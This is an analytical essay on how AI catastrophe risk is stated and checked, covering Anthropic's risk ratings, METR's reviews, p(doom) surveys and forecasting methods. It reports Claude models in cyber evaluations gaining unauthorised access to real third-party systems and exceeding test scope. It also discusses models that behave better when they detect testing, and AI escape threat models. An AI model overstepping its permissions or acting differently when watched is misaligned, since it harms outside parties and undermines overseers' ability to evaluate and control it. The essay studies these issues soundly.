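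Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts to common verbal categories consistently made them less accurate, and the result didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or one particular scoring rule. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Tetlock and Gardner report a similar result in *Superforecasting* (2015): superforecasters became less accurate when a researcher rounded their forecasts even to the nearest five percentage points, whereas ordinary forecasters lost little from rounding to the nearest twenty. Judged by whether rounding reduces accuracy, a forecast of 63% could be falsely precise from one person and not from another.

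Part of the reason is that good forecasters can often safely give probabilities near 0% or 100%, where rounding hurts most. Someone who correctly gives an event a 3% chance has an expected score of 0.029. If the only choices are 25% and 75%, the expected score worsens to 0.078.

These results are good evidence that percentages in forecasts about world politics convey real information, but they may not apply to forecasts of AI catastrophes. The tournament's questions had clear outcomes, mostly within a year, and the forecasters learned how they had scored. A person who gives a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe in 2028 may never have had feedback on such a forecast. A researcher would need a thousand comparable questions to expect even three catastrophes at that probability.

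The Brier score is also insensitive to errors in very small probabilities. If the true probability is 0.3% and someone rounds it to zero, the penalty is 0.003², or nine millionths, which no tournament would detect. Yet with 100,000 lives at stake, the rounding removes 300 expected deaths from a planner's calculation. A digit that makes almost no difference to measured accuracy can therefore matter a great deal to a decision. For rare catastrophes, nobody can show whether the extra digits are worth keeping.

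### Whether numbers mislead the people who use them

The poets also worried that officials who saw a percentage would think it was scientific and act too boldly. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested for this illusion of rigour through survey experiments with national security professionals. Respondents who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information first.

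Putting probabilities in numbers did increase overconfidence when respondents had to make the estimates themselves, especially among those whose estimates were poor to begin with. The researchers thought training might correct this.

If the same holds for AI risk, a government minister reading a company's percentage estimate is less likely to be misled by it than the staff who have to write it. This is only an inference, because the experiments concerned security decisions and the respondents were not assessing hazards created by their own employer. But it suggests that the risk of officials misreading a number is a weak reason to withhold it, and that the risk of the company's staff fooling themselves is a better one.

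### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, moving away from fixed thresholds, and promised Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). However, the misalignment ratings in its series of published assessments are in words.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) began the series as a trial run. It assessed the risk that misaligned models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The assessments that followed covered stronger models.

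| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) kept the risk rating at "very low" while acknowledging that the risk was "higher than for previous models". This is range compression over time. The rating alone did not show the increase, and the added clause gave no indication of its size.

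Even the difference between "very low" and "low" is easy to lose. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) described the February finding as "low, but not negligible", omitting the "very". Six months later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) correctly reported that the rating had risen to "low", the level the earlier article had already given. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called the rating a "number" that had moved, which shows that a verbal rating can also be mistaken for a measurement.

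Anthropic defined what it was rating more carefully than the ratings themselves. The August *Risk Report* from Anthropic (2026) has a section of definitions, which Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) goes through one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A computation in a model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and if it could plausibly affect the output. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs over a broad range of inputs and "context-dependent" if it occurs under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Risk is the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. None of these definitions specifies how much expected harm counts as "low", or how much less counts as "very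 low".

The lack of a scale matters because Anthropic combines many such words. It divides the main part of the risk into known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each, according to Mowshowitz, it considers the probability, the expected harm, and the share of the harm that safeguards would not stop. Anthropic calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader could reasonably take this to mean an 8% probability with half the harm getting through, which multiplies to 4%. Another could just as reasonably take it to mean a 0.1% probability with a fifth getting through, which multiplies to 0.02%, a result 200 times smaller.

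Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" from four lines of argument whose conclusions range from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely". This can be sound, since independent pieces of moderate evidence can add up to strong evidence. If each line independently cut the odds to a third of what they were, the four together would cut them to 1/81 of the original odds. But the four lines are not independent, because they share an assumption. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if the models had strong abilities to act covertly, and it rates such abilities only as "unlikely". A reader can see that this shared assumption weakens the case, but would need numbers rather than words to work out by how much.

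#### Why the rating changed

Anthropic attributed the change in August to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Three of the incidents it was probably referring to came to light on July 30. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models were taking tests of their hacking ability and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, they were on the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a separate case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of the institute's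 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", the old rating. The article attributes the increase in the rating to uncertainty and not to new evidence. The two are hard to separate, because new evidence can make an analyst less certain, and more uncertainty about a small risk usually raises its estimated probability. Suppose an analyst puts a probability at 0.01%, then learns of an incident that leads her to see a one-in-ten chance that the real figure is 1%. Her overall probability becomes 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%, about eleven times what it was, although she still thinks 0.01% is the most likely figure.

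Anthropic's own argument also gives a reason to doubt that it could have rated the total risk "very low". The total includes the risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, which Anthropic rates "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total must therefore be at least "low". This follows without numbers because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, but it does assume that "low" means the same thing in both ratings.

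The February and August ratings are only partly comparable, because both the models and the definition of the threat changed. The August models were more capable. In February, Anthropic included the possibility that models would "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", whereas the August threat model, according to Mowshowitz, excludes honest mistakes. Other things being equal, a narrower definition should lower the rating, so the real increase may have been larger than a single step.

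While gathering transcripts in August to share with outside reviewers, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that nobody at the company had noticed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose risk Anthropic had called "very low but not negligible" in February. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The January incident doesn't prove the February rating wrong, since it was far from a catastrophe and "very low" had implied no particular number of smaller incidents. For the same reason, it is difficult to say what would have proved the rating wrong.

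### What METR could check

The outside reviewers were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has reviewed most of these assessments. Anthropic had called the risk "very low", and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that it was "low". Without a scale, readers can't tell whether METR was disagreeing with Anthropic.

METR (2026) accepted "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main objection, as METR summarised it in March, was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough, because a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual. METR relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record is weak direct evidence. If catastrophes struck at random at a constant rate, five weeks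 without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 31 a year. To treat the record as stronger evidence, we have to assume that a dangerously misaligned model would have caused smaller trouble first and that someone would have noticed. The January incident happened in a test, not in public use, but it shows that smaller trouble can go unnoticed for months.

METR objected more strongly to another "very low" rating in the February Risk Report, for the risk that Anthropic's models would automate research and development. METR found that most of Anthropic's tests in this area had become too easy to reveal differences between models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its May review (2026), METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR could assess whether the argument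 supported the rating even though nobody had defined "very low".

People can agree that a risk is low but disagree about why and how well the evidence supports it, as the review of the August rating for misalignment shows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

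The reason for the low rating matters more here than the word itself. A low rating may still hold for the next model if the risk is low because safeguards work, but it could be wrong once that model is released if the risk is low only because the current model is limited. A percentage would have hidden this difference too.

In November METR reviewed the August section on automated research with much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold meant as an early warning. A threshold with a stated condition gives a reviewer something definite to dispute. But the public could not follow the dispute very far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*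 (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

An outside reviewer can check much of the support for a verbal conclusion. METR could examine the premises, ask whether the tests would have caught a problem, and look for evidence that Anthropic had missed or left out. But it couldn't check the size of the risk, because "low" doesn't specify one. If Anthropic had written "less than one in 10,000 a year", METR could have asked what evidence would justify a bound that strict, and would probably have concluded that nobody has such evidence.

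### When a number would be invented

The best argument for using words is that the evidence doesn't support a precise number. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. The incidents don't supply a figure either. Anthropic's first search found three in roughly 141,000 transcripts, about 0.002%. The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, about 21%. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 10,000 because the tests and the behaviour counted were different, and neither test measured how often such behaviour would lead to catastrophe. An analyst who turned these rates into "0.04% a year" would be making up the figure, and the experiments on security professionals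 suggest that writing it down could make her more sure of it.

A wide range partly answers this objection, as it does for risk matrices. Budescu's experiments indicate that the range works best when it is printed next to the word rather than in a glossary. But an analyst who can't defend even a range of 0.001% to 2% should also hesitate to call the risk "low", because readers will reasonably take that word to exclude 20%.

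Verbal statements about risk are easier to justify when they compare risks or describe what was observed. Anthropic may have had good evidence in April that Mythos Preview posed more risk than earlier models, without being able to quantify the risk from any of them. "We searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity" is more useful than "low" or an invented percentage, and an outsider with access to the transcripts could check it.

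## What a single probability of AI catastrophe says

People who worry about AI often ask one another for their p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The answer is usually just a number, and even an exact percentage is of little use to a reader who doesn't know which event it refers to.

### What a complete estimate includes

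A p(doom) figure is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome, the deadline, any condition (such as someone building very powerful AI) and how strongly people respond to the danger. Public statements rarely give all four. The examples below come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). A dash marks a detail missing from the statement as quoted there.

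| Forecaster | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | – | – | – |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | – | – | – |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | – | – | – |
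| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Extinction | Three years | – | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Williams's 70% assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down, so Williams may not be more pessimistic than Irving overall. If Williams thought regulation or a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, Williams's overall estimate would be 40%.

A forecaster's probability of AI catastrophe can change several-fold depending on which outcomes she counts. Suppose she gives 1% to extinction, 4% to a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, and 5% to a disaster that kills a billion people and from which humanity recovers. Her p(doom) is 1%, 5% or 10%, depending on what she counts as doom. In a tournament summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median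 expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction.

In 2025 the same institute reported that experts on its AI panel gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. It had asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled that scenario. The experts could expect 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario and still be sure that most would pick another. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, the institute reworded its report to match the question after readers objected.

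The deadline matters just as much. Someone who puts the risk at a steady 0.5% a year would estimate 5% for the next ten years and 39% for the next hundred. The probability also depends on whether it assumes that powerful AI will be built. A forecaster who expects a 20% risk if it is built, and a 50% chance that it will be built by the deadline, has an overall estimate of 10%, provided weaker AI could not cause the catastrophe.

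### Two forecasters who both say 12.5%

People most often leave out the human response, which is also the detail that bears most directly on policy. The three imaginary forecasters below agree about the outcome and the deadline.

| | Risk without a strong response | Risk with a strong response | Chance of a strong response | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Ben | 12.5% | 12.5% | Any | 12.5% |
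| Clara | 15% | 1% | 50% | 8% |

Anna's figure is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. She has a strong reason to campaign for safety laws, because making a strong response certain would cut the risk to 5%. Ben thinks the same laws would achieve nothing, so he has no safety reason to support them. Clara gives the lowest figure of the three, but by her estimates a guaranteed response would cut the risk by seven percentage points, almost as much as the 7.5 points by Anna's estimates.

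Publishing Anna's 12.5% can also make it wrong. By her own reasoning, the right figure is 20% if a government finds her estimate reassuring and does nothing, and 5% if the government is alarmed and responds strongly. She would do better to publish the 20% and the 5% separately. The panel of 272 experts on AI risks did something similar by rating each risk with and without further efforts to reduce it.

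### What AI researchers answered

For the widely reported survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offering $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also answered a more general question, in which they had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

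| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines surpass workers at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

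The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to picture, though the survey didn't test this.

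The general question drew the lowest mean, though it should have drawn the highest figures because it assumes that the powerful machines exist and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may assign more of it to the other four.

The choice of average matters too. For the most plainly worded question, the mean answer was 16%, about three times the median of 5%, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist could honestly report either average, or that nearly half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

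Wording had an even clearer effect on the survey's questions about timing. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. On the task question, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

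#### The 85% who did not reply

Critics of the survey often cite its response rate of 15%. Researchers who fear AI might be more likely to respond, which would inflate the figures. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%. One known bias lowers the figures, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates but were less likely to respond.

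These checks make it hard to believe that a few activists produced the result, but they don't establish the exact figure of 5%. In the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than 49% of nonrespondents would have given it at least that chance, the median for everyone invited would drop below 5%, and no check on the survey could rule out such a small difference between respondents and nonrespondents. The difference would have to be enormous for the concern to be rare among AI researchers.

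Selection can also begin before anyone is invited to a survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers optimistic about their field's potential. Grace also concedes that it isn't clear how many respondents were thinking of literal extinction and how many of disempowerment. Some of their written comments suggest that extinction was the smaller part.

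#### Newer surveys

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Later studies have continued to use the 2023 answers as the benchmark, although AI has changed greatly since then.

One of those studies, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), put an adapted version of the plainest question to the audience of a public event at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The adapted version added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which could lead people to leave out any human response. The audience had also chosen to come to an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, so the effect of the added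 word is unknown.

### Reference odds and anchoring

The largest known effect of question wording on estimates of extinction risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the American public. The pseudonymous blogger titotal quotes the result in full in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The institute first asked 912 college graduates to estimate the risk as a percentage. In a follow-up, it gave participants from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

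| Median estimate, by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median estimate given as a percentage made extinction from AI 6,000 times as likely as the death by lightning in the example, while the median given as odds made it a hundredth as likely. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of these medians is wrong by a factor of several hundred.

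The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. One commenter on its announcement blamed the format, since people see "1 in X" mostly in lotteries. Another blamed the examples and, to separate the two effects, proposed an experiment that would give one group percentages with very rare events as examples, and another group odds with everyday events such as coin flips.

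Both explanations involve anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it. In the best-known demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

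Anchoring has held up well in replications. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested it with four other questions on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found strong effects on all four. But their anchors were true statements, which give a hint about the answer that a spin of a wheel does not. For example, they told some people that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away. The lightning example is more like these hints than like the wheel, because a person could reasonably think the researchers expected an answer in that range.

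Percentages may also lead people to overestimate a risk. titotal points out that people mostly use them for chances between 1% and 99%, and that someone who knows nothing about a danger may say "5%" out of modesty. titotal puts the scientific estimate for a crater-forming eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano within 50 years at about 1 in 14,000, so 5% would be about 700 times too high.

AI Impacts doubts that this explains the researchers' 5%. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other rare risks, gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than the rest. Grace also knows of only one study that has found the giant effect. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the effect's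 size and expected it to be smaller in experts and in superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the change of question moved experts a thousandth as much as it moved the public, a median of 2% would still become something like 1 in 30,000.

### Whether published estimates anchor later ones

Anyone who gives a p(doom) today has probably seen other people's. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the medians from the institute's tournament now "serve as a powerful anchor". Part of their argument is that the tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. In any repeat, the easiest way to predict others' forecasts would be to start from the published median. titotal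 describes a more informal process, in which a prominent thinker guesses 5%, a few others defer to the guess, and 5% becomes the moderate position.

Neither account includes a test. The wheel shows that numbers can shift estimates, and the lightning example suggests that they can shift estimates of extinction by a very large amount, but this doesn't mean that published medians have moved the figures people now give. The AI Impacts surveys offer some evidence against a strong effect. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, when the series had no earlier results to copy, and it was the same in 2022 and 2023. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, and so were less likely to have seen published figures, also gave 5%. Answers ranged from 0% to 70%, which doesn't look like the effect of a common anchor either.

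AI systems are a better candidate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the survey's plainest question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, far narrower than the researchers' range. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect both published estimates in the training data and choices developers made when training the models' behaviour.

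The pattern doesn't fit simple copying, because the published median for that exact wording is 5%. The models could be blending several published figures or defaulting to a round number. More expensive models also gave higher answers, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive, which copying alone wouldn't explain. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether the 10% persists. The test would be easier with people, because researchers could show the published median to a random half of the respondents before they answer. If the two halves differed, researchers would still have to ask whether the people who saw the median were biased or had sensibly learned from others, but in either case those people's answers would no longer be independent.

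### What the number signals about its owner

A p(doom) also shows which side someone is on. Narayanan and Kapoor write that claiming a high one seems to have become a way to signal identity and commitment among people who work on AI safety. They give no data for this impression, but the conditions certainly favour such signalling, because the speaker's friends react to the number at once and nobody can check it for years. A sceptic can use a very low figure in the same way.

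Signalling to colleagues can't fully explain these estimates, since half of the respondents to the anonymous AI Impacts survey still gave 5% or more. It is more likely to affect the figures people give in interviews and on podcasts, and those figures usually lack a deadline and a defined outcome.

In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her p(doom) as 15% and presented it as optimistic. It is optimistic compared with estimates of 50%, but pessimistic compared with the AI researchers' median of 5% that year. A listener who had never heard of p(doom) might be appalled that a senior official was optimistic about a roughly one-in-seven chance of AI catastrophe. All of them understand 15% as the same quantity, but they disagree about which probability would be normal or acceptable, and the figure alone doesn't settle that disagreement.

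### What a number exposes

Despite these faults, a probability can reveal disagreements that a vaguer statement hides. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A signatory who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both agree with every word. They might want very different laws and not realize it until they compared figures.

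Grace similarly argues that surveys are useful even when the answers are rough guesses, because such guesses from thousands of researchers refuted the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology already assumes something about how dangerous it is. titotal replies that estimates this uncertain are more likely to confuse than to inform. That objection is strongest when someone uses the number to decide how much to spend on safety, and much weaker when two people compare their numbers to find out where they differ.

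Once experts have stated their probabilities, people can investigate why the numbers differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. If that caused the disagreement, the experts' estimates should change once they read more. But lack of exposure is doubtful as a full explanation, because in the AI Impacts results, respondents who had thought little about the subject had the same median as the whole group.

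Some gaps will come from different definitions or deadlines, and these are easy to clear up. Anna and Ben's disagreement is harder to find because their overall estimates match, so nothing prompts them to look further. They would discover it only if someone also asked each of them to estimate the risk that would remain after a strong response.

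## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe can be justified or checked

A forecaster can define the catastrophe, set a deadline, state her assumptions about how people will respond and still be guessing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on such guesses. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts the open release of AI models because of a forecast owes an explanation to everyone who loses out, and only the forecaster can provide it.

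A forecaster could justify a probability by generalising from past cases, calculating from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for human extinction from AI, because no past case is similar enough, no theory covers it, and people's judgments differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a good track record doesn't help either, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting such rare events. They conclude that the forecasts have no legitimate use in policy, though some steps in their argument are much stronger than others.

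### No obvious reference class

Most risk estimates start from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability. A car insurer looks at accidents among drivers in the customer's city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. No class is uniquely correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the insurer's estimate by about 20%, a difference the insurer can tolerate.

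The choice of which past cases to compare AI with can determine the estimated probability of catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record. If something has happened in s cases out of n, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in the next case. One analyst might compare AI with ten earlier technologies that transformed the economy, none of which wiped out humanity, and get 1/12, or about 8%. Another might compare it with 1,000 important inventions and get 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. A comparison with what happened to animals when humans arrived could give a higher figure than either. The record is also biased, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would have survived to record it.

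Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, because none of them helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. But they concede that finding a suitable reference class is a matter of degree. They quote Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, on a possible Greek exit from the eurozone. Although no country had ever left, a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

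Defenders of forecasting reply that governments already have to judge some dangers with almost no precedents, such as nuclear escalation, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to keep estimating, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. An official who used a reference class to choose between 8% and 0.1% would be relying on the analyst's intuition about which class fits.

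### No theory to calculate from

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid catastrophe, although no human has seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Nuclear test data and physics help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Researchers have no equivalent evidence for AI. Some have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids, and add that they have no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

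Even a large dataset can give unreliable estimates of extreme events. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a power law (a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes), and extends that line to the death of everyone on Earth. This gives a probability of 3 in a billion that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. Changing the slope by 0.5 therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000 (10 to the power 3.5), and the measured slope varied by more than 0.5 over the period studied. A similar chart of deaths from AI would have far fewer points, all from current systems, when the worry is about future ones.

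The risk to humanity from an asteroid also depends on whether people would deflect it, which physics can't predict, so asteroid risk differs less from AI risk than it seems to. Requiring a complete theory would therefore rule out almost every estimate of extinction risk. A forecaster can instead break an AI catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one. This makes her reasoning easier to inspect, but she still has to use judgment at every step.

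### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on how far these judgments differ comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. They answered 172 questions, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and, through a method called reciprocal scoring, for predicting other participants' forecasts.

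Narayanan and Kapoor give these results for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | A quarter said this or less | Median | A quarter said this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', and an expert's estimate of 12% is at least a hundred times that of a superforecaster near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found no special evidence or models behind them. For example, one participant might suppose that AI would cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and another that it would look for resources in space and leave people alone.

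Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They think people may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because their forecasts were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Some participants blamed the format instead. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalls waiting more than a week for replies and finding other people's notes hasty and hard to read.

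A later project makes the format a less likely explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics again failed to change one another's views substantially. Their estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. They looked for short-term questions whose answers might narrow the gap, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow it by only about one point. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

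Temperament or social circles may also influence the estimates. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing concern about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

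Disagreement on this scale shows that many of the estimates must be badly wrong, though not necessarily all of them. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions, but it can't remove a bias that most forecasters share. Taking the mean may be worse. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts make extreme errors so often that their average may never converge, however many experts contribute.

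Holding a subjective probability can still commit someone to a claim that evidence could test. Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and a worried forecaster gives it 10%. Both think that if the world is heading for catastrophe, an AI system has a 50% chance of escaping its developers' control for a week by 2030. If it is not, the sceptic gives such an escape a 1% chance and the forecaster gives it 30%.

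| | Before | After an escape | After 2030 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| Worried forecaster | 10% | 15.6% | 7.4% |

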